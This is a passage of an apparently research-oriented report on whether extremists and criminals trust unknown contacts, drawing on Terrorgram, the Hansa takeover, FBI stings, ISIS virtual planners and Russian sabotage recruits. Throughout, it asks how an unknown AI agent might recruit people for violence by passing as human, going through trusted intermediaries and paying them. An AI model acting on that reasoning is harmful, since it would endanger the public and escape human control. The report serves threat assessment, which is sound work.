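
### After the Terrorgram arrests

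Comparing forums cannot easily isolate the effect of policing, because they also differ in other ways. Comparing behaviour before and after a well-publicised police operation is a better test, though still an imperfect one.

One such operation concerned the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network on the messaging app Telegram. The network published manuals for attacks and sabotage and had ties to the man who carried out a deadly shooting in Bratislava in 2022. In September 2024, American prosecutors announced charges against two alleged leaders, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, including soliciting the murder of government officials. FRONTLINE's *Neo-Nazi Telegram Users Panic Amid Crackdown and Arrest of Alleged Leaders*, a joint investigation with ProPublica, examined how allied channels and chats reacted.

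The first reaction was panic, and the administrator of one allied chat told everybody to leave on the day prosecutors announced the charges. But users stayed at first, and activity increased. They rallied support for the two suspects, attacked the government and tried to expel people they believed were federal agents. One group said Humber had passed on information about an undercover FBI agent since her arrest, and told followers to remove that person from their chats.

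Users became alarmed again later that month, when Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, announced that the company would give the authorities some users' identifying information in response to valid legal requests. They again discussed moving elsewhere, but they also distrusted some of the alternatives. Several warned that American intelligence probably controlled one rival app.

Users voiced clearly more suspicion after the arrests, but few seem to have left at first. It is unknown whether users avoided risky tasks, because counting messages does not separate plans from complaints. The reporting also covers only a few weeks, and a surge of posts from loyal members could hide the departure of others. Even if the audience stayed, the arrests may have damaged the collective by removing the people who ran it. Matthew Kriner of the Accelerationism Research Consortium thought they were probably the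 final blow to the collective, which two years of earlier arrests had already weakened.

### Buyers and sellers after the Hansa takeover

Researchers have better data on the reaction to the police deception at Hansa, the online drug market to which many AlphaBay users moved in July 2017. Dutch police secretly ran Hansa for 27 days. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) reports that, according to Europol, the EU's police agency, the Dutch police monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and gathered 10,000 postal addresses. A Dutch official told Krebs on Security (2017), a website that covers cybercrime, that the plan was to hit users harder by "breaking the trust".

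*A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) examines how users of two Reddit forums about darknet markets responded to the police operation. In the first days after AlphaBay went offline, users worried about fraud and police involvement and debated where to go next. They most often recommended Hansa, which the police were running. They believed that Hansa's payment system made it safer, and only three comments explicitly expressed dislike of the market.

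After police revealed the deception on 20 July, users began to fear that the next popular market was also a trap. Some reasoned that police had steered them to Hansa, so the market now recommended most was probably under police control too. Police wanted to create this kind of doubt, and it made agreeing on a replacement harder for users.

Most commenters still planned to keep trading. Before news of police involvement broke, 132 comments addressed whether to continue. Two commenters said they would stop for good and seven said they would take a break, together about 7%. In the period that included the revelation, about 15% of the comments that stated an intention came from people who said they would stop. Many of those who planned to continue set conditions, such as making only small purchases from sellers they already trusted. Distrust therefore seems to have changed how people planned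 to trade more than whether they planned to trade. However, these were statements on a public forum, and Bradley and Stringhini could not check whether the commenters were really buyers or sellers, or whether they did what they said.

In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) studied behaviour instead of stated intentions. They traced 220 sellers who registered on another market, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. They linked 131 to earlier accounts on AlphaBay, Hansa or both, and found no history for the other 89. Only about 2% of the 220 came from Hansa alone. After the Hansa revelation, arrivals from Hansa levelled off while the number of sellers with no visible past kept rising.

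Van Wegberg and Verburgh suggest that many of these apparently new sellers were old ones who had abandoned their identities. If so, distrust was harmful, because a seller who starts again loses the reputation that attracts customers. Buyers also face more strangers and have less information for judging which of them are honest.

But about two-thirds of the 131 sellers with a known past took no visible precaution when they moved. Dream Market's forum also grew from around 10,000 users at the start of 2017 to almost 20,000 nine months later, so the operation did not drive everyone out of the trade.

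The study can't show how large the effect was. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so it would have sent fewer sellers to Dream Market in any case. Some sellers without a history may have been genuine beginners. The measurements end soon after the operation and don't include sellers who quit altogether.

The seized Hansa database shows how careful sellers were before they learned of the takeover. In *Risky Business?*, Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg (2021) examined the accounts of 1,733 sellers. Security advice circulated widely among these sellers, and they knew the police were interested in them. Yet almost 40% had not switched on an optional protection for their accounts, and insecure habits were common even among the most successful. Precautions take time and get in the way of business, and some sellers may have thought their risk was low.

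Extremists might react more strongly than drug dealers, because a terrorism conviction can bring a much longer sentence. They also have less reason to come back, since drug users may depend on their supply and sellers on their income, while nobody needs to plan an attack. But a committed extremist may care less about prison than a dealer does. The Hansa studies are most useful for showing that even after a major betrayal of trust, most of the people who discuss it can still intend to continue.

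### Why talk of infiltrators says little about caution

Accusations are easy to make, and people make them for many reasons. Some leaders of Ansar al-Mujahideen blamed the hostility of rival forums on spies working for President Obama's government, but most thought the real cause was envy of their videos. On Fascist Forge, calling someone a federal agent was also a way to remind newcomers of their low status. A researcher who counts such remarks will include rivalry, bullying and jokes along with real fear.

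Real fear does not always make people cautious either. They often believe that informants threaten others more than themselves. After the Hansa takeover, many Reddit users insisted that only buyers and sellers who had made mistakes were in danger. Someone who thinks this way can warn others about the police without changing his own behavior.

Members may also suspect the wrong people. None of these studies measured how often members identified a real infiltrator or accused an innocent person. Hansa was popular while police secretly ran it, which shows that a suspicious community can badly misjudge whom to trust.

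Forum posts can also understate how cautious members are. Suppose that 40 members of a hypothetical 100-member forum become afraid of informants, and that 30 of them leave without a word while ten stay and post warnings. A researcher who reads the forum afterwards sees ten worried people among the 70 who remain and may conclude that fear affected one member in seven, when it affected four in ten. This selection effect is a problem for any study based on what people post.

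Avoided tasks are better evidence of distrust because refusing work has consequences. When supporters of Ansar al-Mujahideen declined to upload videos, the forum suffered and its administrators complained. But people may also refuse because they are lazy or short of time, and someone who avoids a task on one site may do it elsewhere.

### Open forums and private chats

Most of this research covers forums that anyone can read, sometimes after registering. Someone who refuses to discuss an attack there may trust the other person in the conversation but not the audience. A private chat has no audience, so only the other person poses a risk. The scarcity of plotting on open forums is therefore weaker evidence of how people would respond to a private message from an AI agent.

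Private contact could make people less careful, because no other members are there to point out that an account is new or that its story has changed. Errai recruited in private while his forum screened newcomers. FRONTLINE reports that in the summer of 2024, after many arrests connected with Terrorgram, an American named Andrew Takhistov allegedly shared one of the network's manuals with an undercover agent. Prosecutors charged him with soliciting someone to destroy a power plant. He had not entered a plea at the time of FRONTLINE's report.

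Extremists could also be more careful with an unknown AI agent than with a stranger on a forum. A forum lets people watch a stranger for months before they speak to him, and the remaining trust that Hegghammer found depended partly on reputations built in this way. An agent that sends an unsolicited message has no such record. The person who receives it may ignore it for that reason alone, and researchers who study forums would not see this happen.

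Researchers have barely been able to test which effect is stronger. David and Risius call closed spaces a promising subject for future work, and the Ansar al-Mujahideen messages became available only because a defendant told the police where to find them. Those messages show the same administrators both voicing suspicion and recruiting in private.

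## Court records of stings that worked

Prosecutors can often read private chats that forum researchers seldom see, because decoys keep the messages. The resulting court cases show that some suspects still answer decoys after many years of publicity about stings.

Mother Jones' *The Informants* (2011) described in detail to American readers how FBI informants build terrorism cases. A Bangladeshi student was later accused of recruiting an undercover agent and an informant to help bomb the Federal Reserve Bank in Manhattan. The New York Times presented his case as the latest to fit a model, and Privacy SOS, a civil liberties blog, called it a familiar story. The method still worked in the summer of 2026. A woman from Albany named Bowie allegedly told several people on social media that she had sworn allegiance to ISIS. Between 16 July and 19 August, she communicated with several FBI sources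 posing as ISIS members and met them in person more than once, according to Long War Journal's *Albany woman charged with plotting to attack New York Capitol* (2026).

### How many American prosecutions involve decoys

Several researchers have counted the cases, but each defined them differently. An early count by the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, covered Islamist terrorism cases after the attacks of September 2001. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk also included right-wing and left-wing defendants in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015). The law professor Sahar Aziz limited her database to cases against Muslims, which she analysed in *Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing "Homegrown Terrorism"* (2023). George Washington University's Program on Extremism counts people charged with ISIS-related offences in its *GW Extremism Tracker* (2023).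 Karen Greenberg, who directs Fordham University's Center on National Security, gave a figure for part of one year in an interview with PBS (2017).

| Source | What it counted | Share with an informant or undercover officer |
|---|---|---|
| New America Foundation | Islamist terrorism cases after September 2001 | A third with an informant, a further tenth with an undercover agent |
| Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk | 580 terrorism prosecutions after September 2001 | 317 (55%) |
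| Aziz | 646 federal cases against Muslims, 2001–2021 | At least 290 stings (45%) |
| George Washington University's Program on Extremism | 247 people charged over ISIS, March 2014 to June 2023 | 56% |
| PBS interview with Greenberg | 17 ISIS indictments in 2017 | Over 80% |

A case can involve an informant without being a sting, such as when a member of a group reports a plot that is already under way. Aziz counted only stings, while the Program on Extremism counted every operation with an informant or undercover agent, which helps explain why Aziz's share is lower. Greenberg's much higher figure is based on 17 indictments, so a few cases either way would change it a lot.

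The Program on Extremism's figure has hardly changed. In August 2016, when prosecutors had charged roughly a hundred people, it was 58%, according to The Soufan Center's *Counterterrorism and Informants* (2016). By June 2023 it was 56% of 247 people, so informants or undercover agents must have featured in more than half of the cases brought in between. Prosecutions have since slowed. In *Homegrown* (2026), Hughes, Vitro and colleagues count 272 people federally charged with ISIS-related crimes by the end of 2025.

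The penalty for trusting the wrong contact is also severe. Of the 247 people in the 2023 count, 213 had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, and the average sentence was 13.4 years.

Decoys work partly because the authorities tend to discover plots when plotters talk. START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, examined 114 plots and found that the authorities discovered 61 of them while the plotters were communicating their intentions. Of those 61 plots, 48 went further before they ended, which would fit stings in which agents let a suspect continue, but would also fit surveillance alone. Informants were the main reason for failure in about 29% of the plots that the authorities foiled, and surveillance in about 36%.

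### The Turtle Island Liberation Front

The Turtle Island Liberation Front was a small anti-capitalist and anti-government group in Southern California. The Intercept's *Longtime Paid FBI Informant Was Instrumental in Terror Case* (2025) uses a federal court affidavit to describe the case against four alleged members.

On 26 November 2025 one of them, Audrey Carroll, allegedly gave eight handwritten pages to a person she took for a comrade. That person had been a paid FBI informant since 2021. The pages, titled "Operation Midnight Sun", described a plot to bomb American businesses across Southern California on New Year's Eve, according to the Justice Department (2025). Carroll had left blank lines below the list of targets, to be filled in if enough comrades joined.

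An undercover FBI agent joined the plot at a meeting on 7 December. Carroll handed out bomb-making instructions there and said she already had some of the materials. She believed she was buying them anonymously, but the FBI could see the orders. On 12 December the group drove into the Mojave Desert to test the devices, with the informant in one vehicle and the undercover agent in the other. On the way, Carroll told another member that what they were doing would be considered a terrorist act. Agents arrested the four as they began to assemble the bombs.

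The suspects used an encrypted chat for their most radical plans and discussed how to avoid detection, but the informant and the agent took part in those discussions. Their precautions were aimed at outsiders and did not protect them from people they had already let in. The agent was travelling to a bomb test with them only five days after that first recorded meeting. The informant's presence may have made a second newcomer easier to accept.

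It is unclear how the informant first won the group's trust. The Intercept notes that the affidavit leaves out how the FBI found the group and how long the informant had known its members before the plan emerged. The decoys were also there in person, so the case is better evidence about trust in new comrades than about trust in an anonymous account.

### A false arms supplier for the Islamic State

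A French operation in 2016 depended much more on online contact. An officer of the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, used the name "Ulysse" and posed as someone who could supply weapons to ISIS. He exchanged encrypted messages with a handler who wanted guns for an attack in France. The handler was in the territory ISIS then held in Syria and Iraq.

The handler arranged for someone to leave about €13,000 in cash for Ulysse in a Paris cemetery. The DGSI then hid disabled weapons in a forest north of the city, and Ulysse told the handler where they were. In November 2016 police arrested suspects in Strasbourg and Marseille, and investigators found instructions for collecting weapons among the Strasbourg suspects' belongings. Defence lawyers attacked the operation as a state provocation. In March 2021 a special court in Paris convicted three men and sentenced them to between 22 and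 30 years.

Ulysse deceived an organisation with long experience of infiltration, so the case is more surprising than those of isolated sympathisers. But the handler had little to lose because he was out of reach of the French police. He risked only some money and other people's freedom. Under the threshold rule for trusting an unknown contact, someone with so little to lose can accept a high chance that the contact is a decoy.

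The men in France had much more to lose, but they could not easily judge Ulysse because the offer reached them through a handler they already trusted. An unknown AI agent could benefit from the same arrangement, since it would need to persuade only one person the others trusted, and that person might have the least to fear.

### Suspects who had reason to know better

Jareh Dalke was accused of espionage, not terrorism, but his case resembles dealing with an unknown AI agent because he never met his contact. Dalke, an Army veteran in Colorado, worked at the National Security Agency for less than a month in the summer of 2022, designing secure information systems. He then tried to offer classified material to Russia but instead corresponded with an FBI employee posing as a Russian agent.

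In August and September Dalke sent excerpts from three classified documents by encrypted email to show what he had. The FBI paid him about $16,500 in cryptocurrency, and he asked for $85,000 for the rest. On 28 September he went to Denver's main railway station, where his contact had told him to make the transfer, and sent five more files from a laptop. FBI agents arrested him moments later. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and in April 2024 a judge sentenced him to almost 22 years in prison.

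Dalke knew far more about computer security than most people who plan political violence, but he still dealt with the decoy. He had told the decoy that he was heavily in debt, and the debt made the money hard to refuse. He had also made the first approach, and a reply may seem safer than an unexpected offer. The payments may have reassured him too, although the FBI could pay him as easily as Russia could.

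Nicholas Young's police experience did not protect him either. Young, a transit police officer in Washington, sent gift-card codes to an informant who he believed had joined ISIS. The FBI arrested him in August 2016 after a investigation lasting several years that involved surveillance and informants, The Soufan Center reports. A jury convicted him of attempting to support ISIS.

These two cases show that knowledgeable people can fall for decoys. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because a security specialist who recognised the danger and stayed silent would have gone unnoticed.

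### A handler who directed an undercover officer

Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian in his early twenties, was a leader of the Maniac Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi network that encourages its followers to film acts of violence. American prosecutors said that from the autumn of 2023 he urged an undercover FBI employee posing as a recruit to carry out bombings and arson against Jews and members of racial minorities. He proposed having someone dressed as Santa Claus hand out poisoned sweets in New York, and later suggested Jewish schools as targets. He also sent manuals on making explosives and poisons to the undercover employee.

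Police in Moldova arrested him in July 2024, and he was sent to the United States in May 2025. He pleaded guilty that November to soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin.

According to prosecutors, Chkhikvishvili told the officer that the group asked applicants for recordings of serious violence. This is an extreme example of a costly signal, because police cannot let officers attack people to pass a test. Yet he kept directing the officer for months without any such proof. He may have wanted an attack in New York badly enough to relax his standard, and he probably thought he was safe abroad.

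An AI agent looking for human helpers would also have to either demand proof that few people would supply or risk contact with undercover officers.

### Could the suspects have acted alone?

Critics of stings argue that many of those convicted would never have attacked anyone without the government's help. They often cite the Newburgh case, in which four men from a poor city in New York State agreed to bomb synagogues and shoot down aircraft. The informant, Shahed Hussain, called himself Maqsood and claimed to belong to Jaish-e-Mohammad, a Pakistani militant group. According to Mother Jones, he steered the main suspect, James Cromitie, towards a more realistic plan and offered to provide the explosives, missiles and vehicles. Years later a federal judge released the men early and called the case an "FBI-orchestrated conspiracy", according to The Intercept.

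Cromitie told Hussain that he knew Hussain could manipulate other people, "but not me, because I'm intelligent". His reasoning was similar to that of the Reddit users who, after the Hansa takeover, thought that only careless people were in danger.

Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk tried to measure how common such cases were. They coded the 317 prosecutions in their database that involved an informant or undercover agent for 20 signs of possible entrapment. These included a defendant with no earlier involvement in terrorism, a crime proposed by the government's side, offers of rewards, and pressure on a suspect who hesitated. Most of the cases showed such signs, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*, and Norris said that facts supporting an entrapment defence were "pretty widespread". The article also cites an earlier count by the journalist Trevor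 Aaronson, who found that provocateurs controlled by the FBI had instigated the plots of 49 of 158 sting defendants.

A sign of entrapment does not establish entrapment in law. Someone with no record of terrorism may still be planning an attack, and researchers who rely on public documents cannot see every conversation. The entrapment defence has seldom worked in court. Aziz found that 36 defendants in her database raised it and all failed. *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) adds that entrapment claims have contributed to a few acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences. Aziz argues that the FBI has manufactured a threat by preying on vulnerable young Muslim men, but she leaves open whether these men would have committed crimes if the government had left them alone.

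Officials reply that they cannot wait to find out whether a sympathiser is harmless. The Soufan Center describes a balance between concern about entrapment and the need to disrupt plots at the earliest stage, before known individuals can attack. Greenberg called the FBI's approach a preventive model. The police cannot easily tell in advance which sympathisers are harmless. Lorenzo Vidino, who studied Americans charged over ISIS, told NPR's Johnson (2015) that they came from all walks of life and all age groups. Rick Smith, a former FBI agent, told The Intercept that confidential sources were essential to investigations but acknowledged that they always got something in return.

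Some defendants brought abilities of their own. Moyad Dannon pleaded guilty after he and another man sold guns to undercover FBI employees, believing that ISIS would receive them, and agreed to make at least 55 automatic weapons, according to the Program on Extremism. John Michael Garza, the Texan arrested in December 2025, allegedly explained to an undercover agent how to use the bomb components he had brought and offered to send an instructional video, according to the Department of Justice. Ammaad Akhtar supplied two loaded guns, but he had also asked for instructions on building an explosive, according to Long War Journal (2025).

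Both sides can therefore cite real cases, and their dispute affects what stings can reveal about trust. If the critics are right about most defendants, court records mainly describe people who were lonely, poor or unable to act without help. The threshold rule already predicts that such people are likely to accept an AI agent's offer. The methods the critics object to also matter, because a suspect who gives in after months of friendship and promises of money may have been very distrustful at first. An AI agent that sent one unsolicited message would have much less with which to overcome that distrust.

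### The plotters who never answer

Even a complete record of stings would leave out the people who refused to talk to the decoy. If an undercover officer sent one message to each of 100 plotters, 80 might ignore it because they never answer strangers, and the police might gather enough evidence to convict 15 of the 20 who replied. The court files would then include 15 people who trusted a decoy and none of the 80 who were too wary to reply.

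Now suppose that all 100 plotters reply, but the police have enough staff to pursue only 15. The number of convictions is the same, so nobody can tell from it whether most plotters are deterred or none are.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. If publicity cut the share of plotters who answered from 40% to 20%, and the police doubled their approaches from 100 to 200, the number who answered would stay at 40. The steady share of ISIS cases involving informants or undercover agents is therefore compatible with either a large rise in distrust or none. To tell which happened, researchers would need the number of people whom decoys approached without success, which the FBI does not publish.

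The people police approach are not typical plotters either. Bowie allegedly announced her oath of allegiance on social media, and an undercover officer first noticed Garza there too. People who advertise their views to strangers are probably more willing than others to reply to one. More secretive plotters may never receive a decoy's message, so their absence from the court files does not show that they would have refused. In the START data, the authorities discovered 30 of the 114 plots only when the plotters were carrying them out, and three only afterwards.

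Occasionally an attacker turns out to be someone whom a decoy failed to stop. Omar Mateen killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. The FBI had investigated him for ten months from 2013 and closed the investigation without charging him. After the attack, FBI director James Comey said that agents had introduced informants to Mateen and recorded his conversations. Mateen may have suspected the informants, or he may have had no plan at the time.

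Elton Simpson exchanged messages with an undercover FBI agent before he and another man opened fire outside an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. When the agent urged him on, Simpson replied that there was no need to be so direct. He was willing to accept encouragement from a stranger, but he did not depend on the agent for weapons or a partner.

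## Real anonymous handlers who found willing people

The officers and informants in these stings were imitating a real type of handler. Members of the Islamic State have guided attackers in other countries through messaging apps, and Russian intelligence services have hired saboteurs across Europe, often without meeting them. These cases show what some people will do for a handler they cannot see and give some idea of who might do the same for an AI agent.

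### Virtual planners of the Islamic State

A virtual planner is a member of a terrorist group who guides attackers in other countries through online messages. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, counted 38 plots and attacks inspired by the Islamic State in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. At least eight (21%) involved a virtual planner, and six of those took place in 2015. Planners were also involved in at least six other cases, some concerning travel to join the group. In total, 19 people in the United States dealt with virtual planners.

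The share was higher in Europe than in the United States. Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, found online instruction in 19 of 38 well-documented plots between 2014 and November 2016. Three of the 19 involved people who had already fought abroad. The European count covers only plots with a link to the Islamic State, while the American one includes plots that the group merely inspired, which probably explains part of the difference. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* concluded that more terrorists were receiving instructions online than before, but that it was too early to call this a new paradigm in recruitment.

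Few of these plots succeeded, and none of the planned American attacks killed a victim. Planners had more effect in Europe, where Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens link a French member of the group, Rachid Kassim, to at least two plots that at first looked like the work of lone attackers. One of the clearest fatal cases is the murder of an 85-year-old priest by two teenagers in northern France in 2016. Another is the April 2017 truck attack in Stockholm, whose driver took directions through an encrypted app, according to *Military Interventions, Jihadi Networks, and Terrorist Entrepreneurs* (Nesser, 2019). For its largest operations, the group went beyond remote guidance, smuggling some of the men behind the Paris attacks of November 2015 and the Brussels attacks of March 2016 into Europe among refugees.

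Planners have had less success in recent years. In *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province*, a study of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, Krause (2025) identified seven plots in Europe between 2020 and 2024 in which handlers guided suspects remotely, mainly through Telegram. All seven failed. Krause left out cases in which prosecutors had trouble proving a link, such as the 2024 plot against a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna.

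These counts may understate planners' success. Investigators usually learn about a planner from a suspect's phone or an informant, so they are more likely to discover one when a plot is foiled. An attacker whose messages are never recovered may be counted as having acted alone, as almost happened with Kassim's recruits.

The known plots failed mainly for reasons other than distrust. The New York Times reported in 2017 that planners had coached a small group in India for 17 months. The recruits trusted the planners and kept following their instructions, but they could not make a working explosive, the pistols they received were rusty, and police were listening to their calls.

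### Why recruits believed the planners

The planners were much less anonymous than an unknown AI agent would be. Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had moved to Syria, was a celebrity among English-speaking supporters of the Islamic State. He was one of about a dozen operatives in Raqqa whom the FBI called "the Legion". According to Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, supporters sought out men like him to approve their attacks, much as earlier extremists had asked sheikhs for religious rulings.

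Emanuel Lutchman of New York found the contact details of another planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, in a document the Islamic State had published, so he had some reason to think he was writing to the real organisation. Other recruits reached a planner through people they knew. In a 2017 plot in Sydney, according to Australian and Lebanese officials, an Islamic State commander put his own brothers in touch with the planner. Nesser adds that plots with no contact with a wider network are very rare in European jihadism, and that experienced activists have often built cells in person.

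Even so, the recruits could not check who was messaging them, and several trusted decoys as readily as they trusted the planner. All three accomplices Lutchman chose were working for the FBI. Justin Sullivan, a teenager in North Carolina, discussed attacks with both Hussain and an undercover FBI agent.

The planners also trusted informants. Al-Sudani arranged for Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a former national guardsman in Virginia, to receive $700. He then introduced Jalloh to a contact in the United States, who was an FBI informant, so that the two could plan an attack. Jalloh had no particular reason to doubt someone a genuine planner had recommended. A court later sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

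One person, Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota, is known to have refused. In 2014 Islamic State members he had met on social media referred him to Hussain and another planner, who asked him to carry out an attack. His refusal became public because he was later convicted of lying about the contact. Most refusals would never become public this way, so the 14 American cases cannot show what share of people agreed.

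### The Bratislava attacker and Terrorgram

On 12 October 2022, Juraj Krajčík, aged 19, shot three people outside a gay bar in Bratislava, Slovakia, killing two. Police said he had no accomplice, according to FRONTLINE's *The Rise and Fall of Terrorgram* (2025). But he had long been in contact with the Terrorgram Collective, the white supremacist network whose alleged leaders were charged in 2024.

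VSquare, an investigative news outlet in Central Europe, reports that several Terrorgram leaders helped radicalise Krajčík, including a fellow Slovak known as "Slovakbro". Krajčík was 16 when they were in contact, about three years before the attack. His manifesto recommended the leaders' writings, according to GCN's *Connections emerge between 2022 Slovakia gay bar shooting and transnational terrorist group*. The Accelerationism Research Consortium's *Terrorgram's First Saint* also identifies a strong motive in "Saints Culture", the far-right extremist practice of honouring killers as saints. Terrorgram honoured him this way after the shooting.

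It is less clear how much practical help he received. VICE News reports that researchers at the consortium found signs that a second person had written part of the manifesto, and evidence that Terrorgram figures may have aided him. But VSquare's *Bratislava Terrorist Radicalized on Terrorgram, Its Members Take Credit* found it unclear whether anyone in the network knew of his plan in advance. Members who claimed credit afterwards had an obvious motive to exaggerate their part. The case is good evidence that a network of pseudonymous accounts influenced a killer, but much weaker evidence that anyone directed him.

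Krajčík may never have had to decide, as the targets of stings do, whether to trust an unknown contact who offered help. As far as police could tell, he needed no partner, so he could absorb the network's ideas for years without relying on any one member being genuine. An informant among his contacts could have reported him but could not have ruined the attack by supplying a fake weapon or failing to turn up.

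An AI agent that joined such a chat could in principle influence people in the same way, without asking them to rely on it. But it would probably have to pass as human, because someone who wants fellow extremists to remember him as a saint may care little about praise from an AI.

### Russia's low-level agents

Low-level agents are people a foreign state hires, often online and for small sums, to carry out sabotage or surveillance. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its low-level agents have photographed military sites, sprayed graffiti and started fires across Europe, according to Euronews (2025).

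*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) covers 145 low-level agents who were active between 2022 and 2025. Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. More than a third took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in more than one country. Intelligence officers generally seem to have worked through handlers and intermediaries so that Russia could deny involvement, though careless security sometimes exposed a direct link.

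Two think tanks, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, keep a similar dataset. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. Of the 172 perpetrators it covers, about 95% had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence, and 44 (26%) had a criminal record.

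Both datasets leave out people whom nobody has caught or publicly linked to Russia. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update, 29 took place before the second half of 2025 and came to light only later. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but they rarely identify the perpetrators.

Riehle (2026) warns in *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* that this selection effect misleads people who call the agents disposable. Court records mostly show the clumsy agents, and those who avoid arrest may be moving on to harder tasks. Schuurman's finding that Russia often reuses its agents supports his argument.

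### How many came through the internet

Schuurman says that Telegram plays a prominent part in both recruitment and coordination. ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence think tank, says that Telegram accounts for "the vast majority of recruitment online". This is Telegram's share of online recruitment, not a measure of how many agents Russia found online.

ICCT gives no overall figure for online recruitment, but it describes several other routes. Friends were crucial in recruiting young people. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Other recruits met handlers or made useful contacts in prison. About 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person.

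Many recruits therefore worked with someone they knew, even if their handler was a stranger. A friend's willingness may reassure a nervous recruit more than the handler's messages do. An AI agent could benefit from such friendships once it had persuaded one member of a group, but the data cannot show how often a stranger's message would be enough by itself.

In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by a network of journalists who cover organised crime, ICDS director Indrek Kannik called mass recruitment on social media "trash fishing". He meant that very few approaches work, but each one costs almost nothing. Most people may ignore such offers, whether from distrust, conscience or lack of interest, but the handler can still find enough recruits.

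### What the agents earned and what they knew

Money was the most important motive in the ICCT data. Handlers often began with a very small payment for a simple task, then raised the pay and the difficulty, sometimes up to major arson or explosives. Around half of the perpetrators travelled to another country for an operation and left straight afterwards. Most of these travellers received only a few hundred euros.

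The 26 people (15%) with a clear pro-Kremlin stance received more money, often several thousand euros. ICCT suggests Russia paid them more because they would take on more sophisticated attacks. Some had approached the Russian services themselves. Dylan Earl led a group that burned down a London warehouse holding military equipment for Ukraine.

The two kinds of recruit also differed in whether they knew whom they were working for. All but one of the 26 believers knew they were serving Russian intelligence, but many of the youngest recruits did not. ICCT counts 11 perpetrators under 18 and another 14 aged 18 to 21, and finds that recruiters lured many of them under false pretences.

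A German security source told OCCRP that low-level agents "often don't even know who they are working for", and may be unable to tell whether it is a secret service or organised crime. Mikhailov (2025), in *Russian Intelligence Recruits Refugees and Migrants in NATO Countries for Espionage*, also finds that recruits often don't know they are part of a Russian operation, and that they get no support after an arrest. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of recruits who did not know who they were working for. Some may have pretended to know less than they did, since ignorance can help a defendant.

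Russia does not always hide its role. RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* describes an August 2025 video that appealed to the patriotism of Russians abroad. Anyone who answered would have had a good idea of who they were working for.

At other times Russian handlers have claimed to serve a different cause. ICCT describes one case in which, after an arson attempt failed, the handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. ICCT also links Islamophobic graffiti in London in January 2025 to a network of Russian-backed channels that posed as right-wing extremists. The channels offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle.

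These two cases are among the closest parallels to an AI agent with a hidden purpose, because in both a disguised stranger offered extremists money to act on their own beliefs. The graffiti suggests that such offers can work, at least for vandalism. ICCT does not report how many channel members ignored the offers.

### Why the risk of a decoy put few of them off

The threshold rule for trusting an unknown contact helps explain why people accept such work. Someone who thinks photographing a building is harmless will expect little trouble even if the client turns out to be a police officer. If that person puts the loss at a quarter of the gain, they would accept up to an 80% chance that the client is police. The threshold is 10% for the plotter who considers arrest nine times as bad as help is good. Both numbers are invented, but they show how the same distrust can stop one person and not the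 other.

Recruits have more to lose as the tasks become more serious, so the level of suspicion at which they refuse should fall. But by then the handler has paid them several times, and they may feel that the relationship is safe. Payment is poor evidence of safety, since the FBI also paid Jareh Dalke, a former National Security Agency employee who thought he was dealing with Russia.

A spokeswoman for KAPO, Estonia's security service, told OCCRP that most collaborators had a criminal background or lived in deprived circumstances, and that money motivated them. A few hundred euros matters more to someone in debt. These collaborators may also have spent little time in the political movements where warnings about informants circulate, so they may never have learned the distrust that forum members express.

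### Belief, belonging and money

The handlers in these cases offered different things and asked for different things in return.

| | Recruits of virtual planners | The Bratislava attacker | Russia's low-level agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main motive | Belief | Belief, belonging and fame | Money, with belief in about 15% of cases |
| Typical task | Killing | Killing | Arson, vandalism, photography |
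| Direction by a handler | Often detailed | Unproven | Usually a specific paid task |
| Knowledge of who was behind the contact | Knew the organisation's name | Knew the network's aims | Often none, except among believers |

Recruits who agreed to kill generally knew, or thought they knew, which cause they were serving. Those who knew least usually did less serious work. This could be because people want to know more about a handler as the task gets worse, or because handlers give the most serious tasks to people who already share their aims, but the data are not enough to tell which.

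The pattern has exceptions. Some paid agents committed serious arson, and Lutchman was ready to kill on the instructions of a man he had found through a document. Belief and money also overlap as motives, since most of the pro-Kremlin believers accepted payment.

### What carries over to an AI handler

The finding that applies most directly to AI agents is that recruits don't need to meet their handler or hear a voice. Virtual planners and Russian handlers did much of their work in text, which a language model can write at least as fluently, so a recruit who never asks who is behind an account will not notice if it is software.

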